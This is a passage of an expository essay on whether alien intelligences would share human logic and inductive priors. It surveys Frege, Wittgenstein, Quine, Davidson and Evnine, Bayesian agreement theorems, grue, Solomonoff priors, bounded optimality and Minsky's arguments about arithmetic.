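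Scholars disagree about whether these madmen think badly or don't think at all. Cerbone (2000), in *How to Do Things with Wood*, finds both views in the same few pages of Frege. Frege writes that we can imagine beings who reject the law of identity, but not that they are right to do so. On this view, logic is a *norm* for thought, and the madmen fall short of it. But Frege also describes logic as the standard for settling conflicts of opinion. If two beings can't disagree without sharing it, logic is *constitutive* of thought, meaning that nothing counts as thinking without it. Cerbone considers the two views incompatible, because a law that nobody can break while thinking can't be a norm for thought.

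Willert (2024), in *Do Logical Aliens Think?*, replies with an example from chess. A player who absent-mindedly moves a knight from g2 to h5 has broken the rules but is still playing chess. A player who is told the move is illegal and sees nothing wrong with that is no longer playing. Willert proposes that logic is constitutive of thinking in the same way, so thinkers can break its laws but have to accept that doing so is a mistake.

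Willert finds this view in Frege's remark that we must acknowledge laws such as identity or "abandon judgement altogether". Frege immediately adds that he neither disputes nor endorses this opinion. On Willert's reading, Frege was noncommittal only about whether our nature forces us to make judgements at all. That reading is possible but generous. Dirk Greimann points out that Frege describes the madmen as having laws of *thought*, so he presumably took them to be thinking.

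Willert's proposal is sensible whether or not it is what Frege meant. It allows for an alien that contradicts itself as often as we do, provided that it treats a contradiction as a reason to change its mind. We could then predict the alien's standards without being able to predict how often it meets them. But the proposal covers only thinking that aims at truth. Just as a person who rejects the rules of chess may be playing draughts perfectly well, there might be creatures that do something other than this kind of thinking and thrive. They would draw no conclusions and so wouldn't count as observers, but they could still exist.

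### Whether "logical alien" means anything

Conant argues that Frege's story fails to describe beings who think against the laws of logic. If someone claims that the aliens' judgements conflict with ours, he means that they can't both be true, so he is already applying the law of non-contradiction to the aliens. If he claims only that their judgements are different from ours, he hasn't described a disagreement about logic, since the moos of two cows are different too.

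Conant thinks it goes too far even to say that logical aliens are impossible. If the words "illogical thought" express nothing, then "illogical thought is impossible" expresses nothing either, because we don't know what we are ruling out. *The Logical Alien* (Strandberg, 2021), a review of a later book by Conant and his critics, says that Conant's answer to whether there could be a logical alien is neither yes nor no. Somebody might still give the phrase a clear meaning.

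In *Rethinking Mathematical Necessity*, Putnam uses a riddle to explain how a sentence can lack a sense until someone gives it one. A king orders a lady to come to the ball neither naked nor dressed, and she comes wearing a fishnet. Before we hear the solution, we know what each word means but can't say what would count as obeying. Putnam thinks we are in the same position with "scientists have discovered an exception to 5 + 7 = 12". He doesn't conclude that nobody can ever revise arithmetic or logic, because "momentum is not mass times velocity" also had no sense until Einstein gave it one.

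Spinelli's review *Sofia Miguens (Ed.): The Logical Alien* raises a good objection to Conant. Conant assumes that to grasp a thought we must grasp what the world would be like if it were true. Edmund Husserl, the philosopher who founded phenomenology, did not assume this. He distinguished nonsense, such as "but or home", from absurdity, such as "round square". We can't picture a round square, but we can wonder whether there is one and work out why there isn't.

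Mathematicians rely on this ability. A familiar proof that there is no largest prime number begins by supposing that there is one, and a reader who could make no sense of the supposition couldn't follow the rest. Husserl seems to be right, so we can understand the suggestion that some thinker obeys no logic at all and still reject it. Conant's point about conflict still holds, because we would need logic to describe such a thinker as disagreeing with us. But that is a limit on how we can describe the thinker, and it would take a further argument to show that no such thinker can exist.

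### Selling wood by the area it covers

Ludwig Wittgenstein complained that Frege never said what the madness would be like. In his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, he imagined people who pile timber in heaps of varying height and charge by the area each heap covers. They justify the price by saying that anyone who buys more timber must pay more. If we tried to correct them by spreading out the logs from a small heap, they might reply that it is now a lot of wood and costs more.

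Suppose logs cost one silver coin per square metre of ground they cover. If forty logs cover one square metre when stacked and five square metres when laid flat, they cost one coin stacked and five coins laid flat. A visitor could get rich by buying stacked logs, spreading them out and selling them.

Wittgenstein concludes that these people don't mean what we mean by "a lot of wood". Cerbone illustrates this by giving them their own word. They call a wide heap "plonk wood", and a narrow heap becomes plonk wood when somebody spreads it out. Nobody would translate "plonk" as "more" on that evidence. If they also say "plonk silver" when they hand over extra coins, "plonk" might mean "more valuable". Perhaps they admire wide heaps, or have religious beliefs about them.

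It is hard to say whether the wood sellers reason differently or only act differently, because Wittgenstein doesn't tell us what they use the wood for. They may value the arrangement, as customers do when a florist charges more for the same twenty roses in a bigger display. In that case they have an unusual custom but use ordinary arithmetic. Or they may believe that spreading logs out produces more wood, which is a false belief about wood that counting the logs before and after might correct.

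The wood sellers would come closest to Frege's madness if they counted forty logs both times, agreed that nobody had added any, and insisted that there were now more logs. But then it would be hard to believe that their word meant "more". Riegelnik's *Understanding Wittgenstein's Wood Sellers* attributes a similar view to the philosopher Barry Stroud, who argued that the more we project our own categories onto the wood sellers, the less intelligible they become.

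Other readers think Wittgenstein wanted to show that people could live with concepts quite different from ours. This disagreement matters less for predicting aliens than it might seem, because we could share every law of logic with the wood sellers and still get their prices wrong until we learned what they were measuring.

### Translating an illogical people

The anthropologist Lucien Lévy-Bruhl had written about "pre-logical" peoples, but the American philosopher W. V. Quine blamed the appearance of pre-logical thought on bad translators. He considered what he admitted was a caricature of Lévy-Bruhl's idea, in which some people accept a sentence of the form "q ka bu q". A lexicographer translates "ka" as "and" and "bu" as "not", so they seem to believe that something is both so and not so. But the lexicographer can only have learned these words by noticing which sentences people accept,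 and their acceptance of this one is overwhelming evidence against that translation. If "ka" means "or", they are saying "q or not q", which most logicians would accept too.

In *Logic and Intelligibility*, Pearson (2011) argues that Quine claims less here than Frege did. Quine says that a translation shouldn't make people deny what is obvious, not that someone who affirmed simple contradictions would be no thinker. He would object in the same way to a dictionary that had them consistently calling red things blue. His rule is less useful when applied to aliens, because what is obvious to us may not be obvious to a creature with different senses and surroundings.

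Donald Davidson, who was strongly influenced by Quine, made more of the *principle of charity*, the rule of interpreting others so that most of what they believe and infer makes sense. We need some such rule because we can't observe people's beliefs separately from the meanings of their words. If a stranger points at a crow and says "blanko", she may be using the word for black, or using the word for white and making a mistake. We decide by assuming that she is usually right about the birds in front of her. (Researchers who infer beliefs and goals together from behaviour have the same difficulty.)

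Davidson used this principle to argue against the idea of a conceptual scheme so foreign that we couldn't translate the language that came with it. To have grounds for calling some noises a language, we need grounds for thinking that the speakers use them to say what they believe. We can discover what they believe only by finding them mostly right about their surroundings, and by then we have translated a good deal. So we have no reason to call the noises a language if we can't translate any of them. Once we can translate most of a language, the remaining differences are disagreements of a familiar kind.

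The obvious reply is that the failure may be ours. The philosopher Simon Blackburn accused Davidson of verificationism, roughly the view that a claim we cannot check is empty. Descartes had warned against assuming that our imagination reaches as far as God's power. Davidson considered a traveller from Saturn whose language we understand and who says he can translate the language of Pluto, although we can't. He asked how we would know that the Saturnian was really translating. The question is fair, but answering it would show only what evidence we have, not what Plutonians are like.

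Pearson defends Davidson against the charge by reading him as holding that a creature can learn the difference between how things are and how they seem only by interpreting others who respond to the same world. Every thinker must then have had, at some time, someone in a position to interpret it. Even if that is true, the Plutonians can meet this condition by interpreting one another. Davidson would also have to show that any two species of interpreter can interpret each other, and a difference in architecture might prevent this. For example, we would struggle to interpret a language whose shortest sentence took a century to say.

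### What anyone with a theory must be able to do

Evnine (2001), in *The Universality of Logic*, begins with what a thinker can do instead of what an interpreter could recognise. He tries to show that any creature with certain general abilities must have particular logical abilities as well. His clearest case is conjunction, the logician's name for "and", which has three basic rules:

- From "A and B", infer A.
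- From "A and B", infer B.
- From A together with B, infer "A and B".

Evnine starts from the general ability to grasp a theory, by which he means only having a view about some aspect of the world, as people in the Stone Age certainly did. Imagine a herder whose theory of wolves is that they hunt at night and that they fear fire. Evnine treats a theory as a set of propositions, so to grasp this one she must grasp both claims together, as one thing. She must see that the theory includes each claim, which gives the first two rules, and that the two claims are enough to make up the theory, which gives the third. So she has a concept that works by all three rules. Evnine then applies the principle of charity, which says that if a creature treats certain inferences as basic to a concept, we should take the concept to be one for which they are valid. The herder's concept is therefore "and".

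The step easiest to doubt is that she must grasp the claims as one thing. A chart shows a harbour to the north and a reef to the south without any symbol that joins them, and a mind might store all its knowledge this way. Evnine requires his thinkers to have beliefs, and he writes that he can't see what it would mean to call a being rational if it had no sentence-like representations. He also requires them to have a single location, which excludes God and the Borg of *Star Trek*, a collective mind spread over many bodies. A mind that stored all its knowledge in charts would fall outside his conditions, so it would not refute his argument, but SETI might still find one.

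Evnine concludes that if a rational creature must be able to grasp theories, then every rational creature has "and". He doesn't try to prove that his conditions are necessary for rationality. Still, his conclusion makes it somewhat harder to defend the idea of a rational alien without "and", since anyone who does so has to accept that the alien has no view about any aspect of its world.

His claims about the other logical words are weaker. For "if", he claims only that a creature which understands inferences must have some concept that lets it infer B from A and "if A then B". For "or", he gives up the textbook rule that "A or B" follows from A, because many people refuse to accept it even after coaching. Humans are his one agreed example of a rational species, so he can't call an ability universal when many humans lack it.

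Evnine's main opponent is the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who argued in 1986 that we can find out which inferences a creature can make only by studying its psychology. Cherniak describes each kind of creature by its *feasibility ordering*, a ranking of inferences from easiest to hardest. He accepts that some creature's ordering could be the reverse of ours, so that it would do advanced logic easily but be unable to infer A from "A and B".

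Cherniak holds that such a creature could still have the concept "and" as long as it makes *some* of the inferences that are valid for "and". Two creatures could then share the concept without having any inference in common. Evnine finds this requirement implausibly loose. He adds that Cherniak supports it only by denying that any logical abilities are universal, which is the point in dispute.

Evnine has the better case on this inference. Advanced proofs have many lines, and a creature that couldn't pick out one thing from all it had established would soon get stuck. But his argument fixes only a few entries at the easy end of the ranking. "A and B" also implies "it is not the case that either A is false or B is false". That inference is just as valid, but most of us have to stop and think about it. An alien might see it at once and labour over steps that we take without noticing, so Cherniak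 is right about most of the ordering.

### People who reject classical laws

In *Penser comme un Autre*, Wannberg (2021) complains that the debate over Conant's logical aliens doesn't engage enough with real cases. Some of the most useful are professional logicians who reject part of classical logic, the standard system descended from Frege.

*Intuitionists* hold that a mathematical statement is true only if there is a proof of it, so they reject the law of excluded middle, "A or not A". Clarke-Doane, in *What is Logical Monism?*, illustrates the disagreement with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. A classical logician will say without a proof that either the conjecture or its negation is true, while an intuitionist will say so only given a proof of either, or at least a sure method of finding one.

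Spinelli observes that neither camp seriously thinks the other has stopped reasoning logically. We can also convert between their logics. In the basic logic of "and", "or", "if" and "not", a statement is provable classically exactly when its double negation is provable intuitionistically. Intuitionists also keep non-contradiction and all three of Evnine's rules for "and". If alien mathematicians were intuitionists, we could accept every step of their basic logic, though they would reject some of ours.

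*Dialetheists* go further and hold that some contradictions are true. Their standard example is the sentence "This sentence is false", which seems to be false if it is true and true if it is false. The philosopher Graham Priest concludes that it is both. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so dialetheists need a *paraconsistent* logic, in which it doesn't. They must also give up a rule that most people find obvious, that from "A or B" and "not A" we may infer B. Let A be the paradoxical sentence and B be "the Moon is made of cheese". On their view A is true, so "A or B" is true, and A is also false, so "not A" is true. The rule would then let us infer B, which is false.

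Quine said that a paraconsistent logician who denies non-contradiction "only changes the subject", because he no longer means "not" by "not". That is hard to believe of Priest, who rejects the law but uses the word as everyone else does when talking about trains or the weather. Other philosophers understand him well enough to argue with him, which counts against the view that rejecting the law makes thought impossible. Putnam at one time defended a weaker law as unrevisable, namely that not *every* statement is both true and false, and dialetheists accept this too. These human cases suggest a shared core smaller than classical logic. Priest himself argues that there must be a common core, since we sometimes have to reason across different subjects at once.

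Clarke-Doane doubts that anybody can say what the core is. One logician has proposed a trivial logic in which nothing is inconsistent with anything. If that counts as a logic, the core is empty. If it doesn't, we have to choose the weakest logic that does count, but whichever one we choose, we can apparently describe a slightly weaker one.

He also questions whether facts could settle which logic to use. A community might use the word "valid" for what intuitionists can prove. We could agree with them about what follows under each set of rules and still differ over whether to assert that Goldbach's conjecture is either true or false. He compares this with pure geometry, where Euclid's straight lines and those of curved spaces are equally good objects of study. If he is right, a more intelligent alien wouldn't necessarily adopt our logic by learning more.

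These logicians are still weak evidence about a thinker who differed from us in every way at once. They grew up among people who reason classically, and they agree with their opponents about almost everything. Davidson could say that we understand them because of that agreement.

### What a shared logic leaves open

Suppose that every alien does accept the three rules for "and". Whenever "A and B" is true, A is true as well, so an alien whose degrees of belief are consistent can't be surer of "A and B" than it is of A:

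P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Humans often fail even this. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda, and most participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

An alien that never made this mistake could still have almost any *prior*. The inequality restricts how the two probabilities compare, but not how high either should be. Two aliens could look at the same stellar spectra and, without breaking any law of logic, disagree about whether stars are mostly hydrogen, with one giving the claim a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01.

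Logic doesn't supply concepts either, such as that of a chemical element, which Payne's discovery depended on. And knowing that a species had some word for quantity wouldn't help us if it used the word as the wood sellers do.

The arguments also establish very little about the procedures a thinker uses. Willert's thinkers must give up a contradiction when they find one, but finding it can take enormous work. The most direct way to check a set of beliefs for consistency is to go through every combination of true and false for its basic claims. Ten claims have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. A mind that could check a billion cases would give up inconsistent beliefs that we might hold all our lives, even if we shared its standards.

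## Mathematical results on when different reasoners agree

Two aliens with the same logic can start from opposite priors but may come to agree if they keep seeing the same evidence. Statisticians and economists have proved several theorems about when such reasoners end up agreeing. Each theorem requires the reasoners to share something at the start, and it isn't obvious that an alien would share it with us.

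### Evidence against a prior

Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | true) / P(evidence | false)

Suppose a believer puts the odds on a hypothesis at 1,000 to 1 in favour, and a doubter puts them at 1,000 to 1 against. Each observation they share is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, so it doubles both people's odds in favour.

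| Observations | Believer's odds | Doubter's odds | Doubter's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | about a million to 1 | about even | 51% |
| 20 | about a billion to 1 | about 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The believer's odds are always a million times the doubter's, but after twenty observations both are more than 99.9 per cent sure. Someone who started with odds of zero would still be at zero, because doubling zero doesn't change it.

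The example assumes that the two agree on how much each observation counts. Suppose an alien thought the same observations were twice as likely if the hypothesis was *false*. It would grow doubtful as fast as we grew confident.

### Merging of opinions

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result, covering every prediction about an endless series of observations. In *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, Parmigiani (2012) summarizes the result as showing that all rational agents who are "not too opinionated" eventually agree.

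Let P and Q be the probabilities that two observers give to events in the series. The observers must rule out the same events, so that for every event D,

P(D) > 0 exactly when Q(D) > 0

They may disagree as much as they like about anything that both consider possible. Each of them can then be certain that, as they share more observations, the largest gap between their predictions will shrink to nothing:

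max over E of |P(E | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(E | x₁, …, xₙ)| → 0

Here x₁ to xₙ are the observations so far, and E is any event in the rest of the series.

Opinions can be slow to merge. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* describes two agents who watch the same coin. The coin lands heads 65 per cent of the time, but one agent starts out expecting 11 per cent and the other 89 per cent. After 600 tosses, they put the chance of heads on the next toss at 63.5 and 64.7 per cent. But they still differ by 23 percentage points on, roughly, whether the long-run share of heads will be above or below 64 per cent.

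Ana and Ben, the birdwatchers who saw a hundred black ravens, don't meet the condition. Ana gave "all ravens are black" even odds, so she gave an endless run of black ravens a probability of at least a half. Ben was sure of the coin toss, so he gave it a probability of zero. Suppose they never run out of ravens to watch. If Ben is right, a white raven will soon turn up and Ana will come to agree with him completely. If all the ravens are black, Ben will still give each new one a 50 per cent chance of being black. *Merging and testing opinions* proves that the condition is essentially necessary for merging, as well as sufficient.

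In the theorem, agreement is certain only according to the observers' own beliefs, so they have no guarantee of agreeing if the truth is something they both ruled out. We also cannot assume that an alien would rule out the same things as we do. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* treats failure of opinions to merge as the typical case, and calls for restrictions on beliefs based on what we know of human behaviour, ideally from experiments. Economists can restrict beliefs this way for people, but applying the same restrictions to an alien would assume that it resembles us, which is what we were trying to establish.

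### The same data with different meanings

Two observers can agree about what they will see next and still disagree about what causes it. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, study people who see the same signals but aren't quite sure how to interpret them. In one example, a country may be hiding a nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors who found radioactive residue at three sites would probably take it as proof, but if they found it everywhere in the country, they would start to suspect their instruments.

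Suppose two inspectors run so many tests that both know the rate of positive results is 60 per cent. The first thinks that rate is three times as likely if there is a programme. The second thinks it is three times as likely if there isn't, because it looks to her like the result of a faulty instrument. If both began at even odds, the first now puts the probability of a programme at 75 per cent and the second puts it at 25 per cent. They make identical predictions about future tests, so further tests can't resolve their disagreement.

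Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a tiny doubt about the signals can be enough to make disagreement between two people last. Each person may be almost certain of learning the truth and almost certain that the other will not. In their main example, disagreement lasts if the probabilities people give to surprising signal rates fall slowly as the rates get more surprising, but not if they fall exponentially. The two people's beliefs may even come close for a long time before drifting apart again.

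Payne and Russell's disagreement about hydrogen was of this type, because Russell accepted the lines in her spectra but not her interpretation of them. He accepted her conclusion after reaching it by other means. An alien with only one of those kinds of evidence might not have accepted it.

### Agreement through conversation

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considered two people who have the same prior but different evidence, unlike Blackwell and Dubins's observers, who have different priors and the same evidence. He proved that if the two people's probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

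In Aumann's illustration, two people regard every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, while the other gets tails and gives heads 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knew how many tosses the other had made, each could infer less from the other's figure, since 2/3 could come from one head or from three heads in four tosses. But they could keep exchanging revised figures until they matched.

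Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as a version of another of Aumann's examples shows. A four-sided die shows 1. Dora learns only that the number is 1 or 2 rather than 3 or 4, and Emil learns only that it isn't 4. Each assigns a probability to the die showing 1 or 4, which is 1/2 for Dora and 1/3 for Emil. Dora knows Emil's probability because she knows the number isn't 4. Emil knows Dora's because it would be 1/2 whichever pair she had. They still differ because Emil can't rule out a 3, and in that case Dora wouldn't know his probability. If he now announces 1/3 and she replies that she is still at 1/2, he can rule out the 3, since with a 3 her probability would have dropped to zero. He then moves to 1/2 as well.

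Such conversations needn't be long. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two people with a common prior can very probably bring their probability estimates within ε of each other by exchanging about 1/ε² bits, however much each knows. Getting within ten percentage points takes on the order of a hundred bits.

This requires honesty, trust and a common prior but, unlike deference, doesn't require either party to be the better judge. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who had always had exactly the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann saw that his theorem might count against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. He didn't think this was conclusive, because such people may still suspect each other of systematic bias. If Harsanyi is wrong, we and an alien could keep exchanging probabilities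 and still disagree, without either side making a mistake. Each could attribute the remaining difference to the other's prior.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) describes ways to reach agreement without a common prior. These still require the two sides to communicate, and a SETI researcher guessing what unknown senders think cannot communicate with them.

### Green, grue and free lunches

Some differences between priors survive any amount of evidence that we could have collected so far. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word *grue* to show this in his *new riddle of induction*. Here, an object is grue if it is green and somebody observes it before the year 2100, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. If we had observed a thousand emeralds, all green, we would normally infer that all emeralds are green. But all thousand are also grue, and if we inferred that all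 emeralds are grue, we would expect the first one dug up in 2100 to be blue.

Each emerald observed before 2100 is equally likely under both hypotheses, so even a thousand of them leave an observer's odds between green and grue unchanged. A single new emerald in 2100 would show which hypothesis is right, but by then somebody could define another word with a later date.

Learning by induction requires us to separate predicates we may project into the future from those we may not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains. Goodman's test was entrenchment, meaning how often people have already used a predicate to make predictions. "Green" is far more entrenched than "grue". But entrenchment depends on a species' history, so aliens with a different history could project different predicates and still meet Goodman's standard.

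"Grue" looks artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered by introducing a second word, "bleen", which means blue if somebody observes the object before 2100 and green otherwise. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green" as grue if somebody observes the object before 2100 and bleen otherwise.

Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, replies that the argument works only if this symmetry is perfect, and that perfect symmetry defeats it. Perfect symmetry would require rewriting all of science in grue-like terms, including the chemistry of emeralds and the physics of light, and the result might be just another notation for the same facts. If Norton is right, translation may be enough to resolve our apparent disagreement with aliens whose whole science is grue-like. Aliens with only one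 or two grue-like predicates would really disagree with us, but the rest of their physics would probably give them reasons to drop those predicates.

The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert published in 1996, shows that if every possible pattern is equally likely, every method of learning does equally well on average on cases it hasn't seen. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) compares counting only unseen cases to judging a search only by the new places it visits.

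Five boxes each hold a black or a white ball, for example, and a learner opens three and finds black every time. The last two boxes could hold black and black, black and white, white and black, or white and white. If these are equally likely, a learner gets one right on average whether they guess black for both, guess white for both, or toss a coin. Ben's prior makes the same assumption of equal likelihood, so nobody who holds it can learn anything about the next raven from the ravens already seen.

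An *inductive bias* is whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. Wolpert's theorem implies that any alien that learns successfully must have an inductive bias suited to its world.

A related theorem concerns the search for the best solution to a problem, such as the highest point on a map. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state exactly when all search methods do equally well. The possible maps must be equally likely, and shuffling the heights among the places on any of them must always give one of the possible maps. Real landscapes don't meet this condition, because points near a summit are usually high, and Igel and Toussaint find that practical problems in general are unlikely to meet it. So some biases work better than others in our universe. Aliens who have survived in it presumably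 have some of these biases, though the theorem doesn't show how many we share.

### A prior built from computer programs

Solomonoff induction, the ideal behind Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple, starts from a prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s and that seems to owe nothing to human tastes. Take a *universal* computer U, which can emulate any other computer if it gets the right instructions, and feed it random bits. The prior probability of a string of data s is the chance that U prints s:

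P_U(s) = Σ 2^(−|x|), summed over every program x that makes U print s

Here |x| is the length of the program in bits. A 10-bit program adds about a thousandth to a string's probability and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so strings with short programs are the most probable. A program for "always green" should be shorter than one for "green until 2100 and then blue", which would solve the grue problem.

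But the length of a program depends on the computer. Suppose U can emulate another universal computer, V, after reading 100 bits of instructions. Any program for V then becomes a program for U that is 100 bits longer, so

P_U(s) ≥ 2^(−100) × P_V(s)

The same holds in the other direction, with its own constant. Priors built on different universal computers therefore differ by at most a constant factor, however long the data, a result known as the *invariance theorem*. *Law without law* (2017) describes how researchers use this result to justify picking any universal computer they like. With a long record the choice matters very little, because neither prior gives zero probability to anything the other allows, which is the condition for merging. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* applies the same theorem to the ravens and finds that a learner whose prior gives some weight to the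 true law will end up with the right probability that all ravens are black.

When the record is short, the constant can determine what a reasoner predicts, because a difference of 100 bits changes a hypothesis's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Suppose two aliens have seen the same 50 bits and want to predict the next one. On the first alien's computer, the shortest program that prints the record followed by a 0 has 20 bits, and the shortest that prints it followed by a 1 has 70. On the second alien's computer, the lengths are reversed. Each length differs by only 50 bits between the computers, which is within the 100 that the theorem allows. Yet if the shortest programs dominate, the first alien gives odds of about a quadrillion to one that the next bit is a 0, and the second gives the same odds that it is a 1. An observer who starts with odds of 2^100 to 1 against a hypothesis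 needs 100 observations that each favor it 2 to 1 to reach even odds.

The constant can also be much larger than 100. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a string of a million random bits, to which an ordinary computer gives a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). He then defines a second computer that prints this string if its input is 0. If the input begins with 1, the second computer drops the 1 and processes the rest as the ordinary one would. The second computer is also universal, but it gives the string a probability of at least a half.

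Most people would say the second computer is rigged. Müller tried to express that judgement mathematically. The rigged computer can emulate the ordinary one after one bit, but the ordinary one needs about a million bits to emulate the rigged one. He imagined a random walk among all universal computers, in which each random bit of input moves the walk to whichever computer the current one then emulates. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each computer in the long run, those shares would give a natural weighting, and the rigged computer would get almost none.

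Müller shows that no such shares exist by constructing an endless chain of universal computers. The walk moves from the first to the second with probability 1/2, from the second to the third with probability 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. A walk that starts on the chain has at least a 28 per cent chance of following it for ever and never coming back. He can get fixed shares by confining the walk to a smaller set of computers, but then he must choose the set.

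Müller traces the failure to renaming. Someone who records the state of a gas in bits can list the particles' positions first or their velocities first. Changing the code turns one acceptable weighting of computers into another, and nothing in the mathematics favours either. He concludes that every attempt to remove the arbitrariness must fail. He has proved this only for his own method, but the argument from renaming is persuasive. It is close to Goodman's argument, since exchanging "green" for "grue" is also a renaming. An alien might still share our view of the rigged computer for reasons outside this mathematics, such as which machines are easy to build. Marvin Minsky's search through very simple machines was an attempt to find common ground of that sort.

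### Minds that run out of time

No program can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, so no actual observer reasons by it. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, have a similar objection to perfect rationality in general. A chess program that works out the best possible move may take 10^50 times too long, and it will lose on time. They propose a standard called *bounded optimality*. An agent meets it if it runs the best program that its own architecture can run:

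best program = the l that maximises V(l, M, E), among all programs l that run on M

Russell and Subramanian judge an agent's program by V, its average performance on architecture M across the set E of situations the agent may face. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. Some of them play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected results under tournament rules. A faster computer may have a different best program, so Russell and Subramanian call their standard "machine-dependent".

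In the simplest case, each unit of time a procedure takes lowers the value of its answer by a fixed amount c. Russell and Subramanian prove that the best procedure is then the one with the highest q − ct, where q is the quality of its answer and t is the time it takes.

Suppose two minds each choose between two answers by taking samples and going with the majority. Each sample independently has a 70 per cent chance of pointing to the right answer. A right answer earns 100 points, and each second of thought subtracts 5. The slow mind takes one second per sample, and the fast mind takes a tenth of a second.

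| Samples | Chance of being right | Slow mind's net score | Fast mind's net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 65.0 | 69.5 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 63.4 | 76.9 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 58.7 | 81.2 |
| 15 | 95.0% | 20.0 | 87.5 |
| 25 | 98.3% | −26.7 | 85.8 |

The slow mind should take one sample and the fast mind fifteen, although both are maximising the same score. They would then give different answers about 32 per cent of the time. Two slow minds would disagree more often, 42 per cent of the time, so having the same architecture doesn't guarantee agreement either.

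Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argue in *One and Done?* that people may be in the slow mind's position. They find that, under reasonable assumptions about how long sampling takes, making many quick decisions based on very few samples can be the best strategy in the long run, even though each decision is worse than it could have been. This might explain why people whose judgements look roughly Bayesian often choose each answer about as often as it is likely to be right, even though they would do better if they always chose the most likely one.

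In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) extends this kind of explanation to human intelligence as a whole. He argues that much of what we think of as intelligence is a response to limits on our time, computation and communication.

A human lifetime offers less than a million hours of experience, so we have to learn from little data. Early humans who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived, so we had to evolve strong inductive biases. By contrast, the language model GPT-3 was trained on over 400 billion tokens of text, which Griffiths compares to someone talking without a break since the first pharaohs. Lifespan also affects how long exploration is worthwhile. A creature that lived for ten thousand years would have reason to keep trying unfamiliar things long after we had settled for what we knew.

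Each of us also has only one brain, with a fixed capacity. *Less is More* (2025) adds that the brain's energy budget severely restricts how much we can keep in mind at once. Griffiths thinks this is why we break problems into subgoals. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube use methods that take around 50 moves and have intermediate goals, such as completing one side. The instructions fit in a short booklet. A computer with a very large table of solutions never needs more than 20 moves, but its solutions have no stages a person would recognise. Go experts have described some computer play as alien for much the same reason.

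Griffiths concludes that subgoals aren't a necessary part of intelligence, because a mind with enough computation could plan all the way to the end. That is true in principle, but planning a chess game to the end can take a huge amount of computation, and every physical mind has some limit. Aliens are therefore likely to take shortcuts too, though not necessarily ours. If they are mortal animals with one brain each, they share our limits on time, computation and communication to some degree.

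The limit on communication is the easiest one to imagine an alien lacking. Griffiths attributes teaching, and partly language, to our inability to copy the contents of one brain into another. Computers can directly copy what they have learned, and some aliens might too. They would need to put their reasons into words much less than we do, and we might struggle to get an explanation from them even for a conclusion we could check.

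## Would other intelligences arrive at our arithmetic and physics?

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky argued that limits on time, space and materials push evolving minds towards the same basic ideas, so we could converse with aliens if they wanted to. He warned that his arguments were "very weak", but they have been influential. The physicist Daniel Whiteson once asked the linguist Noam Chomsky whether aliens would have language. Whiteson said on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast in 2025 that Chomsky was fairly confident they would at least do arithmetic, apparently because of Minsky's work.

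### Ideas with no close neighbours

Minsky expects aliens to have symbols for objects, causes and goals, and he calls one of his arguments for this "economics". A scene with 50 features contains about a quadrillion combinations of them, so a creature that remembered only whole scenes would almost never meet the same one twice and could not learn from experience. If it divides scenes into objects, it can recognise a river it has drunk from before, even in different weather. It also needs the idea of a cause, to pick out the few earlier events that help to predict a later one, and the idea of a goal, to decide how to spend its time.

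Minsky is probably right that a mind with limited memory must break the world into parts, but it needn't choose the same parts we do. A creature that lived by smell might divide a meadow into drifting plumes of scent and have no word for a flower. Minsky also expects aliens to break hard problems into subgoals, though he saw no way to prove that they must. The Rubik's cube computer that Griffiths describes works without subgoals.

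Minsky's other argument, "sparseness", is that some ideas are so simple that nothing else closely resembles them. Suppose we try to build a number system that leaves out 4. Two and two must make something, so let them make 5. Then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9, and once all the sums work again, we have only renamed the numbers. Or suppose that 139 and 145 are the same number. Then 6 equals zero, and 4 plus 5 equals 3. Minsky's explanation is that there are very few short sets of rules, each with a vast number of consequences. If we alter the consequences slightly, we can't expect another short set of rules to produce the altered version.

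He says that a system in which 6 equals zero is useless for keeping track of real things. But on a twelve-hour clock 12 equals zero, and three hours after eleven o'clock it is two. So ordinary arithmetic does have a simple alternative that works for telling time, although a farmer who used it to count sheep would get the same number after losing twelve of them.

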